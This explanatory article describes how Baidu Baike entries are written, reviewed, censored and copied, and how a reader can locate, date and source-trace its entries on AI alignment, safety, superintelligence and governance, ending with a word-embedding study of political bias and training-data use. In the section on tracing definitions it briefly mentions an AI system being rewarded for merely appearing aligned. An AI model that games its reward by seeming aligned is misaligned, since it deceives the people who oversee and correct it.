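# Baidu Baike's entries on AI alignment, AI safety and superintelligence

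## How a Baidu Baike entry is written, reviewed and changed

Baidu Baike (百度百科) is the largest Chinese-language online encyclopedia. It belongs to Baidu, the Beijing company behind China's dominant search engine. Registered users write its entries (词条), and Baidu reviews edits before publishing them. Baidu opened the site on 20 April 2006. The Signpost's *Baidu Baike launched in China* (2006) covered the launch within a month, so the press reports that give 2008 are wrong. The encyclopedia passed 30 million entries in 2025, and Baidu counts about 8 million registered contributors.

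A reader looking up the risks of AI on Baidu Baike will need four terms. AI alignment (人工智能对齐) is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. AI safety (人工智能安全) is the prevention of harm from AI systems, though the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". Superintelligence (超级智能) is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains. Effective altruism (有效利他主义) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good for others.

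### Growth while Wikipedia was blocked

The Chinese authorities first blocked Wikipedia in parts of the mainland in June 2004, then blocked it for about a year from October 2005. Baidu Baike opened midway through that second block. The Signpost reported that it was not a wiki. Users could submit articles, but editors reviewed them before publication, and the site followed Chinese censorship guidelines.

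Liao (2015), in *Harnessing the Power of Collaborative Filtering*, compared how Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia control what gets in. He estimated from the serial numbers of entries that Baidu Baike reached 100,000 entries in three days. Chinese Wikipedia, which began in November 2002, took four years to reach that number. By September 2012, Baidu Baike had 5.3 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia had 527,000. Liao argues that China's block on Wikipedia gave Baidu Baike crucial early popularity. Baidu Baike also benefited from good placement in Baidu's search results and from text that its users copied from Wikipedia.

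China blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia on and off for years, and has blocked every language edition since 23 April 2019. Baidu Baike had 15.2 million entries in February 2018, according to Baidu's own figures in CoinDesk's *Baidu's 'Wikipedia' Now Logs Revisions on a Blockchain* (2018), and the number has roughly doubled since. But as of 2013 the average entry had been edited only about 3.5 times, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how closely they are scrutinized.

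### From account to published text

Anyone can read Baidu Baike without an account, but editing requires one, and early press coverage described real-name registration. When Liao studied the site, editors also had to write in simplified characters, because Baidu had chosen a text encoding that lacked the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. He doubted that Baidu chose it for technical reasons, since its Japanese services already used an encoding that handles both. Of 97 privileged editors on the 2012 list, 77 gave a place of residence, all in mainland China.

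The editor types the text, adds headings and links, and enters references in a separate box. The references appear at the foot of the page. A submitted edit goes through review before it appears on the site. According to Liao, salaried Baidu employees did most of this reviewing, out of sight of other users, and the site's basic rules told contributors to "subordinate completely to the unified management of Baidu Baike". On Chinese Wikipedia, a new edit appears at once, and other volunteers keep it or undo it in public.

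Liao's evidence on the rules ends around 2012. Four years later the *Securities Times*, a Chinese financial newspaper, suggested that machines did most of the reviewing, and editors complained that Baidu rejected harmless changes without a clear reason. Practice may have shifted between the two accounts. Either way, outsiders cannot learn who or what approved a given sentence, or why. In a 2014 chapter on the site, the media scholar Zhang Gehao reported that Baidu published no updates between 23:00 and 8:30 Beijing time. The official reason was the volunteers' health, but the pause may have just made reviewing easier to manage.

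Reviewers can reject good edits. In 2012 a Chinese gynaecologist tried to correct the entry on cervical ectropion, a common and usually harmless condition, and Baidu's reviewers refused the change. After a media outcry, Baidu restricted medical entries to licensed medical professionals. Zhang reports that Baidu's business partners then added promotional material to some of these entries.

An editor whose changes are approved earns points. Under the rules Zhang described in 2014, experience points raised a user through 15 ranks, while gift points could be exchanged for goods ranging from snacks and stationery to fridges and phones. In 2019, the South China Morning Post's *How Baidu built an encyclopedia with 16 times more Chinese entries* profiled Jiang Ting, a graphic designer from Inner Mongolia. She spent three to four hours a day on the site and had edited more than 30,000 entries, mostly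 about Korean pop stars. She had enough points to buy an iPhone 11. Zhang objects that the scheme rewards editing regardless of quality. Baidu has a "high quality" tag for entries that pass a further check, and about 1,400 of Jiang's entries carried it, or roughly one in twenty.

Senior editors faced looser rules. As of 2014, a user with 2,500 experience points and more than 85% of edits approved could become a "core" user if Baidu's employees agreed. Liao describes an inner circle of about 100, the Kedou ("tadpole") group. Baidu's employees chose its members in private, sent them monthly and seasonal gifts, and held them to rules on appraisal, leave and penalties, much as if they were employees too. Their edits normally went through "green channels" without review by Baidu's staff, so some of the most prolific editors bypassed the check even in the years when it supposedly applied to every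 edit.

Academics and other specialists can have Baidu verify their identity. In 2019 the site had an expert team of over 2,500 members, including university professors. By February 2026 Baidu cited 100,000 experts, a figure that probably includes looser kinds of cooperation.

### Locked entries and forbidden content

As of 2013, Baidu had locked the entries on senior Chinese leaders, Baidu itself and its chief executive, Robin Li, so ordinary editors could not change them. Other subjects had no entry, including the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. According to Zhang's chapter, the site would not publish text containing blacklisted words or anything negative about government officials. Editors writing about subjects such as officials and the military may cite only official sources, for example party newspapers.

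Any website hosted in mainland China needs a state licence, and laws including the Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law oblige Baidu to censor its content. Baidu's own editing rules are more specific, and Liao found seven categories of material marked for deletion. One of them, "reactionary content", covered malicious criticism of the state system, attacks on state agencies and officials, disruption of public order, and stirring up disputes over ethnicity, religion or region. It also covered superstition, cults, and links to any of these. Documents that overseas activists said had leaked from Baidu in 2009 describe keyword-filtering software and directives from the authorities. Liao considers the documents convincing, and they are consistent with other reports on Chinese websites.

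Censorship in a particular entry is much harder to spot, because users write most of the text and help oversee it. *Who's the Boss?* (2013), from Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, matched thousands of Chinese Wikipedia articles with their counterparts on Baidu Baike and on Hudong, a Chinese rival, to find what was missing. But a gap may exist because of an order, because a reviewer was nervous, or because nobody had bothered to write about the subject.

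None of the forbidden categories mentions AI. An entry on AI governance would come closest to them, since it has to describe what the Chinese state does. For a technical subject such as alignment, carelessness is probably a bigger danger than these prohibitions, because Zhang found that reviewing was lax outside politics.

### The 2021 limit on version history

An entry's version history is the record of its earlier texts. In May 2018 CoinDesk noticed that each past revision now carried a hash, a short code that a computer derives from a text and that changes if the text changes. Baidu stored the hashes on its own blockchain, a ledger that is hard to rewrite, and a spokesperson said the aim was to help ensure the encyclopedia's credibility. But the ledger was of little use to readers because outsiders could not open it, even to check whether it recorded the editor's name, the time or the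 reason for a change.

In March 2021, Chinese internet users went through entries' edit histories with the site's comparison tool and claimed that South Koreans had been rewriting entries on Chinese history on a large scale. Baidu responded by closing the tool and the old versions to ordinary users. Access now required membership of the "Baike Expert Group" at level 4, or professional status at level 6, and in both cases an approval rate above 85%. Baidu said it wanted readers to get accurate information without interference from outdated versions.

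Ordinary readers can no longer see when an entry was created, how many people wrote it, or when a definition was added. If someone removed a paragraph of criticism, the page doesn't show it. Readers can still see the current text, its references and, since November 2018, a discussion page. Earlier versions of some entries are also saved elsewhere, mainly in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

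### Copying, paid edits, hoaxes and machine-made errors

The oldest complaint about Baidu Baike is that its entries contain copied text. In 2007 Florence Devouard, then chair of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, said of it, "That might be the biggest copyright violation we have." Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text if they credit Wikipedia and share the text under the same terms. Liao notes that Baidu instead put its own copyright notice on every page, and that phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopaedia" turned up in its entries. Baidu replied that its users supply the content. It took copyright complaints by post, and Wikipedia's volunteers said theirs got no substantial answer. The foundation decided not to sue. Chinese Wikipedia's contributors estimated that at least a tenth of its new entries also contained copied text, but it had a task force to deal with the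 problem.

Readers may mistake agreement between two encyclopedias for independent confirmation when both contain the same copied text. This can also happen with Baidu's Chinese competitors. In 2025 a Beijing court ordered Douyin Baike, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, to pay 8 million yuan for copying 600,000 entries from Baidu Baike.

Paid promotion mostly harms entries on companies and people. In 2016 the *People's Daily* reported that editors had repeatedly removed negative information from the entry on Ezubao, an online lender that turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. The edits made Ezubao look like a low-risk investment. Baidu stated that year that it had no link with the firms that sell such edits. It has deleted articles in repeated crackdowns and persuaded the shopping site Taobao to remove advertisements for paid editing. Baidu itself launched a similar service in 2015, which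 lets entrepreneurs and artists pay for control over their own biographies.

Hoaxes can get into Baidu Baike when they sound technical enough. In 2010, a spoof about China's high-speed railways spread online. It included an invented professor and two invented physical effects, the "Xiaerxiefu force" and the "Steven King effect". Somebody soon added it to Baidu Baike's entry on high-speed rail. The author admitted it was a joke, but it stayed in the entry until July 2011, when it was deleted after a newspaper quoted it as fact.

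Errors are sometimes corrected, usually after outside pressure. A long entry on "earthquake clouds", which supposedly appear before a quake, treated them as real based on a single false reference. Experts rewrote it in 2017, after the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the national association for science and technology pressed for a change. Few entries have such organizations monitoring them. An insult added to a dead playwright's biography in 2013 remained there for five years, and in 2019 a court held Baidu responsible for defamation.

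The newest problem is text written by AI. After chatbots became widely available in late 2022, users began to complain that others were pasting AI-written passages containing factual errors into entries. It is unclear how common this is, but a hurried or automated review is likely to let through fluent prose with a plausible reference.

### AI drafting and BaiduWiki

Baidu announced AI features for the encyclopedia in 2024. According to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, AI was helping to draft entries by January 2026, particularly in medicine. A clumsy machine-written passage may therefore come from a user or from Baidu's own process, and a reader is unlikely to be able to tell which without the version history.

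AI also produced BaiduWiki, the international version, in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese. Accounts differ on when it opened. A *South China Morning Post* report of 12 February 2026, reprinted by Hiru News, cites the Wayback Machine as evidence that the site went live "on Monday", which would be 9 February. Other accounts say it opened on 30 January and that Baidu added a link from its Chinese pages on 9 February. The later date may therefore be when the existing site became easy to find. Baidu deleted its post on X, which might have helped settle the date.

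According to that post, BaiduWiki held one million entries, which several AI agents had helped to translate. That is about one for every thirty Chinese entries, so many subjects will have no translated entry. A translated entry repeats any errors in the original and can add new ones. The word 安全 is an obvious source of mistakes because the translating system has to choose between "safety" and "security" each time it occurs.

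## Reading the entries on AI alignment and safety, and comparing them with Wikipedia

### Finding the entries

Chinese writers use several names for AI alignment, so a reader who tries only one may wrongly conclude that Baidu Baike has nothing on the subject. The same goes for superintelligence. These are the titles to try:

| Title | Meaning | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能对齐 | AI alignment | 对齐 alone usually means lining up text on a page |
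| AI对齐 | AI alignment | May lead to the entry above or duplicate it |
| 价值对齐 | Value alignment | Also common in writing on business ethics |
| 人工智能安全 | AI safety or AI security | See below |
| 超级智能 | Superintelligence | Also the Chinese title of a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom |
| 超人工智能 | Artificial superintelligence | Leaves out enhanced humans |
| 有效利他主义 | Effective altruism | 利他主义 alone is altruism in general |
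| 人工智能治理 | AI governance | May cover only China's own policy |

The existence and content of these eight entries are unconfirmed. The close comparisons of Baidu Baike with Wikipedia cover Chinese history, politics and medicine, and don't quote entries on AI risk, so there is no reliable definition, list of risks, date or set of references to report for any of the eight. A reader who opens an entry can still work out a good deal about where it came from.

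The title 人工智能安全 needs the most care because 安全 can mean either safety or security. In 食品安全 it means food safety, but in 网络安全 it means cybersecurity and in 国家安全 national security. The AI entry could therefore be mostly about hackers who fool image-recognition systems, stolen data and threats to the state, with little on the dangers of the AI itself. The words 失控 (loss of control), 对齐 (alignment) and 灭绝 (extinction) suggest that an entry is about safety, while 攻击 (attack) and 数据泄露 (data leak) suggest security. BaiduWiki's English title doesn't help, because it shows only how the translation system rendered 安全.

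An entry's age may also matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described a marked shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community discusses safety. For most of the preceding five years, it was unclear whether Chinese scientists and officials shared Western fears of catastrophe. An entry written before the shift is probably more likely to be about security.

A missing entry doesn't show that Baidu suppressed the subject. As Yang and Roberts note in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), only an internal list could settle how many gaps come from censorship.

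Effective altruism may have a thin entry for a simpler reason, which is that the movement has been wary of broad outreach in China. In 2018 the careers organization 80,000 Hours noted the risks of trying to build a broad effective altruism community there. A later post on the movement's forum, *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, still advised against "broad-based, low-fidelity outreach". The post also mentions Chinese translations of two books, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (AI新生) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (危崖). If either appears among an entry's references, the editor had at least come across the relevant literature.

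### Dating an entry

Ordinary readers lost access to the version history in 2021, so they have to date an entry from indirect evidence, starting with its references. The newest reference shows that somebody edited the entry after that source came out, but it doesn't date the sentence it supports, because editors can add new references to old sentences. The oldest reference is almost no help, since an entry written last month could cite Bostrom's book from 2014.

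Baidu Baike's references usually include the date the editor consulted the source, labelled 引用日期. The earliest of these dates is the best clue on the page to a date by which the entry existed, but an editor can type a wrong date or copy the whole list from another site.

Events mentioned in the text also help to date it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of researchers and public figures signed. A passage about the statement must have been written after that. But an entry that doesn't mention it isn't necessarily older, because the editor may have left it out.

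Quotations in other works can show that a sentence existed by a particular date. Academics cite Baidu Baike often enough that *How are encyclopedias cited in academic research?* (Li, Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2021) studies the practice alongside citations of Wikipedia and Britannica. Searching Chinese papers and theses for the entry's title together with 百度百科 may turn up such quotations. If a paper contains the same sentence but doesn't credit Baidu Baike, the sentence could have been copied in either direction.

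An archived copy is firmer evidence because it preserves the text as it stood on a known day. If two copies differ, the text changed between their dates. As with BaiduWiki's disputed launch, a page may have been online for some time before the archive first saved it, so the date of the first copy may not be the date the page was created.

Suppose an entry on AI alignment describes the 2023 statement, its earliest consultation date is March 2024, and the Wayback Machine first saved it in June 2024. The entry probably existed by March 2024 and certainly by June. The passage on the statement dates from May 2023 or later, but the entry itself could have begun years earlier.

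### Tracing a definition of alignment

Definitions are short and editors tend to borrow them, so they are a good place to look for an entry's sources. AviationSafetyX Wiki's copy of Wikipedia's *AI alignment* article defines alignment as getting AI systems to pursue the "goals, preferences, or ethical principles" that a person or group intends. The main Chinese alternative comes from Peking University. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim as making AI systems behave consistently with 人类的意图和价值观, "human intentions and values".

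Wikipedia's definition leaves open whose goals count, so an AI that faithfully served one company or government could qualify as aligned. The survey by Ji and colleagues refers to humans in general, which sounds more demanding but doesn't address disagreement among them. A Baidu Baike entry that mentions a person or group (个人或群体) and then goals, preferences and ethical principles probably derives from Wikipedia. One that uses the phrase "intentions and values" (意图和价值观) may derive from the survey.

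The "may" is important because short phrases recur. *大模型新手指南*, a beginner's guide in Baidu's language-model library PaddleNLP, describes alignment as making a model's behaviour consistent with 人类预期或价值观, "human expectations or values". That is close to the survey's wording, but two people could easily arrive at it separately, so a match of five or six characters is weak evidence.

A longer match is stronger evidence that an editor used the survey. Ji and colleagues organize the field around four goals, called RICE after their English initials: robustness (鲁棒性), interpretability (可解释性), controllability (可控性) and ethicality (道德性). They also divide alignment research into "forward" (前向对齐) and "backward" (后向对齐) alignment. If an entry contains all four goals in the same order and the same division, its editor almost certainly used the survey or something derived from it. It could well be the latter.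 *What is AI alignment?* (Jonker and Gomstyn, 2024), an explainer on IBM's website, also lists controllability and ethicality, and an editor could have translated those terms from there without seeing the Chinese paper.

Direct copying from a Chinese source leaves long runs of identical characters, sometimes with the same typing errors or faulty references. Translation from English leaves no such runs, so the reader can compare the order of ideas instead. After its definition, the Wikipedia article distinguishes aligned from misaligned systems. It then explains that designers struggle to specify everything they want, so they use simpler proxy goals such as human approval, and that a system may be rewarded for merely appearing aligned. An entry that makes these points in this order is probably a translation, even if every sentence sounds natural in Chinese. An independent entry would share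 the basic facts but arrange them differently and cite other works.

Wikipedia's public history can then narrow down the date. If the Chinese sentence matches a wording that Wikipedia used for only a few months, the translator probably worked from a copy made in those months. Chinese Wikipedia is also worth checking, because the Baidu Baike editor may have copied an existing translation from there.

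The risks an entry describes are another clue to its sources. Ji and colleagues cite the 2023 statement near the start of their abstract, including its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Xiong, 2023), a survey from Tianjin University, starts from two ideas about highly intelligent systems. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources. Xiong concludes that development must combine capability (智) with goodness (善). This pairing is unusual enough that an entry using it could be traced to the survey.

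Other Chinese texts on alignment deal with more everyday problems. PaddleNLP's guide covers hallucination (invented facts) and offensive output. *企业人工智能价值对齐* (Wang, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) reviews research on value alignment in companies and lists algorithmic bias, hallucination, invasion of privacy and false information. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (Yi and Xie) concentrates on the ethical values and biases built into large models.

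An entry on alignment could therefore leave out extinction because of what its editor had read. Someone who worked from Baidu's guide or a management journal would have had little reason to mention it. For a technical entry, this seems more likely than censorship, and readers can check it because the entry's references or borrowed phrases should point to that literature.

### Checking an entry on governance

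Official texts are the best check on what the entries say about governance. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) in October 2023. It calls for human control of AI and equal rights for all countries to develop it, and it opposes exclusive blocs. The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) came out in September 2024, and version 2.0 followed a year later. A cybersecurity standards committee published it, so 安全 is translated as "safety" in the document's English title and as "security" in the committee's English name.

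The two versions of the framework help date an entry. The 2024 text divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. Version 2.0 added the wider effects of that use, such as those on society. An entry that has only the original two categories is out of date, or at least drew on a source that was.

A reader should also check whether the entry presents these documents as law, which would be a factual error. The initiative is a diplomatic statement and the framework is guidance. Binding rules appear elsewhere, for example in the measures on generative AI services that took effect in August 2023.

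Word-for-word overlap means less here than in an entry on alignment, because an encyclopedia has good reason to quote an official document and Baidu's rules push editors toward official sources on matters of state. The text around the quotation is more revealing. An entry could reproduce the initiative perfectly without telling the reader how other governments regulate AI or what critics say about China's approach.

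### Setting an entry beside Wikipedia's

Wikipedia gives every version of an article a permanent link. Anyone comparing the two sites should note that link and try to save a copy of the Baidu page on the same day, since either text may change.

Overall quality scores are not very dependable. Huang, Li and Yu (2020), in *网络百科词条质量评价研究综述*, reviewed the research on rating online encyclopedia entries and found that human ratings were often inconsistent and that entries were generally weaker than authoritative sources. Wikipedia is therefore not a gold standard either. It is better to record things that two people would count the same way, such as whether the entry mentions extinction, who gives the warning, which critics it names and how many of its references a reader can open.

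Differences in length can distort even these counts. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), whose title refers to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" rule, notes that English Wikipedia and Britannica differed in their coverage of US politics partly because Wikipedia's articles were much longer. The paper also warns that comparisons with sites such as Baidu Baike may yield trivial results, because these sites deliberately follow different policies. For studies of bias, it suggests comparing an article directly with the sources it cites. For alignment, that means reading the survey or news story behind a claim to see what the editor left out.

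The two encyclopedias may differ in scope on superintelligence. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Superintelligence* defines it as a hypothetical agent more intelligent than the most gifted humans, and adds Bostrom's broader definition. The article reports disagreement over how likely AI is to surpass people, and includes the view that humans might become much more intelligent by evolving or modifying their biology. A Baidu Baike entry under 超人工智能 ("artificial superintelligence") would probably cover only machines. That narrower scope would not be a fault, but a reader should check whether the entry also reports the disagreement about AI surpassing people. An entry that includes warnings of extinction should also name somebody who rejects them, such as the AI pioneer Yann LeCun.

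Wikipedia's *Effective altruism* describes a philosophical and social movement that advocates "impartially calculating benefits and prioritizing causes". Impartiality separates the movement from ordinary charity, where people often give to causes close to them. A Chinese entry that defines effective altruism as donating efficiently omits this more controversial half of the idea. The entry should also cover Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. If it describes him only as a generous billionaire, it is either very old or badly neglected.

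Alignment also has Chinese critics. Sun and Wang argue in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* that values can also flow from AI to people, and that the usual approach to value alignment is too centred on humans. They would treat humans and AI as two subjects that have to balance each other. This is a minority position, but a Baidu editor could cite it as a Chinese source of criticism, so a lack of foreign references would not excuse an entry with no critics.

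### How far the findings on political entries carry over

*Mediated Massacre* (Schneider, 2018), the most detailed comparison of the two encyclopedias, examined their entries on the Nanjing Massacre of 1937 as they stood on 8 April 2015. Chinese Wikipedia's entry had 122 sources in Chinese, English and Japanese, while Baidu Baike's had 41, almost all from mainland China. Baidu Baike's references were also incomplete, so readers could not trace the historical documents the entry mentioned.

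The entries differed most on the death toll. Wikipedia's entry explained why the number is hard to calculate, discussed the political symbolism of China's figure of 300,000, and set out Japanese positions ranging from complete denial to estimates of more than 200,000. Baidu Baike's entry included only methods that gave totals above 300,000. It presented the Japanese side mainly through right-wing denial and left out most of the debate within Japan. Schneider found Baidu Baike's account more coherent but one-sided, and Wikipedia's uneven, with changes in writing style and even switches between simplified and traditional characters.

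Schneider found that much of the text was the same in all the encyclopedias he examined. The entry on the site of Sogou, a rival search company, was essentially a shortened version of Baidu's. He thought it plausible that Baidu had copied from Wikipedia and the others from Baidu, but he couldn't confirm it without the editing histories. Anyone tracing the definition of alignment will also need those histories to confirm where it came from.

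Dechun Zhang (2020), in *China's Digital Nationalism*, found a similar pattern in entries on the arrest of Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada detained in December 2018. Wikipedia's entry had 95 references and Baidu Baike's had 25, of which 23 were media articles and two were government documents. Baidu's entry was largely a timeline and omitted the background to the arrest and China's later detention of two Canadians. About 11% of the text matched Wikipedia's, while the overlap between Baidu Baike and two mainland rivals was 64% and 75%. Entries on the same arrest will share names, dates and official statements, so an 11% match does not necessarily indicate copying.

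Each study looked at a single event, chosen because it stirred up nationalism. The result may be very different for a subject where China's honour is not at stake. Several teams have compared entries on one such subject, medicine, including Sun, Yang and Zheng (2021), in *Evaluation of the Liver Disease Information in Baidu Encyclopedia and Wikipedia*. But Baidu restricts medical entries to licensed professionals, and there is no such licence for alignment, so good medical entries would be weak evidence that the ones on AI are good.

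Chinese media coverage of AI risk is probably a better guide to what an editor can write. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected more than 60 mainland pieces about four Western essays, including *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*. The Chinese summaries were generally credible and conveyed the urgency of the originals, but they often avoided discussing US-China competition and the Communist Party's control. Chinese publications can evidently discuss extinction. If Baidu Baike follows the same pattern, its entries on alignment and superintelligence could describe the technical danger fairly well, and Schneider's finding about missing controversy would most likely apply to its entry on governance.

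His finding about references could apply more widely, because it may have as much to do with editors' habits as with politics. Although most of the literature on alignment is in English, an editor can now use surveys such as those by Xiong and by Ji and colleagues to write a competent entry without reading anything in English.

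## How far the entries shape what readers and language models learn

People may read an entry on alignment on Baidu Baike itself, or get its contents from a chatbot that was trained on it or looked it up. Most published figures cover the whole site or Baidu's main app, so they are only indirect evidence of a single entry's reach.

### Search ranking, traffic and trust

When a search term has its own Baidu Baike entry, Baidu usually puts the link at or near the top of the results. Hudong, a rival encyclopedia, sued in 2011, alleging that Baidu pushed Hudong's pages down in favour of its own. A high ranking means that someone who searches for 超级智能 (superintelligence) will probably see the link, but it doesn't show how many people search for the term or click on the result.

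The encyclopedia's ranking in Baidu's search results also matters less than it used to. Baidu began adding AI-generated results on a large scale in 2025, according to Lü Zhetong's (吕哲彤) *千次4.9元，百度这回想把搜索API打到地板价* (2026). The AI's answer now appears at the top of the page. 凤凰网's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) attributes some of Baidu's lost advertising revenue to this layout, because users who already have an answer click on fewer advertisements. Links to the encyclopedia presumably lose clicks in the same way. In August 2026 Baidu also introduced interactive "knowledge cards", the Beijing News (新京报) reported. These mostly cover school science and mathematics, so they don't yet look like a replacement for an entry on alignment.

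The web analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that Baidu Baike's homepage had nearly 295 million visits in March 2024, compared with 67.9 million for Chinese Wikipedia's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu closes Wikipedia-like app as focus shifts to generative AI service Ernie Bot* (2024). Most of Baidu Baike's visitors were in mainland China, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong preferred Wikipedia.

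The 295 million figure doesn't measure the readership of any one entry. Someone who searches for 人工智能对齐 (AI alignment) and clicks the result may never see the homepage. Baidu Baike had about 27 million entries at the time, so if the visits had been spread equally, each entry would have received about 11 a month, but a pop star's biography probably gets thousands of times as many readers as an entry on a technical term. An entry's own view count, if the page displays one, or figures for how often people search for its title would be much better evidence.

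Baidu closed the encyclopedia's separate app on 30 June 2024. That is weak evidence of decline, since users could still reach the encyclopedia through a mini-program in Baidu's main app. The fall in the main app's monthly users is stronger evidence. They dropped 18%, from 735 million in June 2025 to 604 million in September 2026. According to GeekPark's *互联网流量，崩塌了* (2026), Baidu's management says people increasingly put their questions straight to AI assistants. The most popular assistant in China is ByteDance's Doubao, though counts of its monthly users range from 419 million to 528 million.

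Lü warns that the app includes a news feed, so its user numbers don't measure searches. But the official count of search engine users in China also fell, from 878 million to 782 million during 2025. Baidu Baike depends on search for its readers, so it has very likely lost some of them.

King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) describes a comparison of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, six of them in languages where ChatGPT was available. Readership grew more slowly in those six, but the researchers found no sign that it had fallen.

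Evidence on whether readers trust Baidu Baike is older and mostly anecdotal. A Chinese press report in 2014 observed that students often accepted its content uncritically, while the *People's Daily* reported in 2016 that many members of the public were sceptical. Professionals have been fooled too. In 2013 a documentary on China Central Television, the state broadcaster, called the Soviet campaign during the Prague Spring "Yuri's revenge", a name that a hoaxer had taken from a video game and added to Baidu Baike. In 2015 the *Southern Metropolis Daily* reported that a security guard had created an entry presenting himself as a famous bodyguard and had allegedly used it to defraud people.

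These cases prove that some people believed an entry, but they don't show how common that is. Academic citations are also limited evidence, because a citation shows only that the author consulted the page. Thousands of papers cite Baidu Baike, although far more cite Wikipedia or Britannica.

### Yang and Roberts's test of political words

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts asked whether software learns different political associations from Baidu Baike than from Chinese Wikipedia. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. An algorithm gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts across a large body of text, so "purse" is near "handbag" and far from "airplane".

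Another team had already trained Word2Vec embeddings on each encyclopedia, with 300 numbers per word. Yang and Roberts put the two sets on a common scale and kept only the words that appeared in both. They also used a third set, trained on *People's Daily* articles from 1947 to 2016, as a benchmark for official language.

They compared ten categories of words. For most of these, three Chinese speakers agreed on a representative word, such as "election". The researchers then took the 50 words closest to it in each encyclopedia and removed any that didn't fit. For historical events and for people the Communist Party denounces, they simply used the names. Each word then received a score:

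score = average closeness to positive words − average closeness to negative words

The scores were calculated from two word lists. One reflected Chinese propaganda, with words for stability and prosperity as positive and words for chaos and decline as negative. The other was a general dictionary of positive and negative words. The effect size is Baidu Baike's average score minus Wikipedia's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

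The table gives the results, with p-values in brackets. A negative number means Baidu Baike's text led to a less favourable result than Wikipedia's. The last column comes from a separate test on news headlines and uses a different scale.

| Category | Propaganda words | General words | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 (0.01) | 0.06 (0.60) | −0.04 (0.04) |
| Democracy | −0.50 (0.05) | −0.56 (0.03) | −0.04 (0.06) |
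| Elections | −0.27 (0.13) | −0.33 (0.05) | −0.02 (0.48) |
| Collective action | −0.66 (<0.01) | −0.09 (0.34) | −0.05 (0.01) |
| Denounced figures | −0.91 (<0.01) | 0.50 (0.99) | −0.01 (0.54) |
| Social control | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.68 (0.01) | 0.03 (0.13) |
| Surveillance | 0.09 (0.32) | 0.73 (<0.01) | 0.00 (0.91) |
| Communist Party | 1.05 (0.02) | 1.39 (<0.01) | 0.03 (0.05) |
| Historical events | 0.14 (0.19) | 0.27 (0.01) | −0.02 (0.26) |
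| Praised figures | 0.59 (<0.01) | 1.17 (<0.01) | 0.06 (<0.01) |

Of the 20 effect sizes, 18 were in the direction Yang and Roberts predicted, and 14 had a p-value of 0.05 or lower. The differences between Wikipedia and the *People's Daily* were similar in size, so Baidu Baike's language on these subjects was fairly close to the party newspaper's.

The result for denounced figures is odd because, with the general dictionary, Baidu Baike appeared more favorable to dissidents than Wikipedia did. The researchers suspected that Baidu Baike had too little text about these people for clear associations to form. Of the 18 figures they checked, 12 had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, which was 16 times larger.

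For the headline test, Yang and Roberts labelled about 5,000 randomly chosen Chinese headlines by sentiment and used them to train three kinds of classifier. They trained each kind once with each set of embeddings, so only the embeddings differed. They then tested the classifiers on more than 12,000 Google News headlines that contained the political words. The table shows the results for the most accurate kind, a neural network called TextCNN, which matched the human labels 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's.

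Overall accuracy was almost the same, but the mistakes differed. The classifiers that used Baidu Baike's embeddings rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than those that used Wikipedia's, and headlines about figures the party praises more positively. One headline reported that Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and a Wikipedia classifier rated it positive, while a Baidu Baike classifier rated it negative. The Wikipedia classifier made mistakes too, rating a headline that blamed freedom for "cancel culture" as positive when human readers and the Baidu Baike classifier rated it negative.

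Yang and Roberts admit that they can't separate the effects of censorship from those of the other differences between the two encyclopedias. Censorship affects who becomes an editor and what those editors know, so nobody can observe what Baidu Baike would look like without it.

### What this means for chatbots and AI risk

The 2021 study tested word embeddings, which are much simpler than today's chatbots. These embeddings give a word the same numbers wherever it appears, while a large language model represents it differently depending on context. Yang and Roberts thought the differences would probably affect larger models too, but didn't test any.

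Developers have used Baidu Baike as training data for large models. *YuLan* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 12 billion parameters that a team at Renmin University in Beijing built. The team trained it on about 1.7 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Encyclopedias supplied 18 billion tokens, about 1% of the raw text. The team trained on the encyclopedias three times and on most other material only once, which raised the encyclopedias' share to 3.2%.

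That 3.2% includes Wikipedia, so Baidu Baike's own share must be smaller. But websites often copy Baidu Baike's entries, and the general web pages that made up 72.6% of the training text may have included some of those copies. Only about a sixth of all the text was in Chinese, so much of what YuLan learned about AI risk could have come from English sources. The team further trained the model on 42 million examples of instructions and answers, and then on human preferences. Either step could change how it answers a question about extinction.

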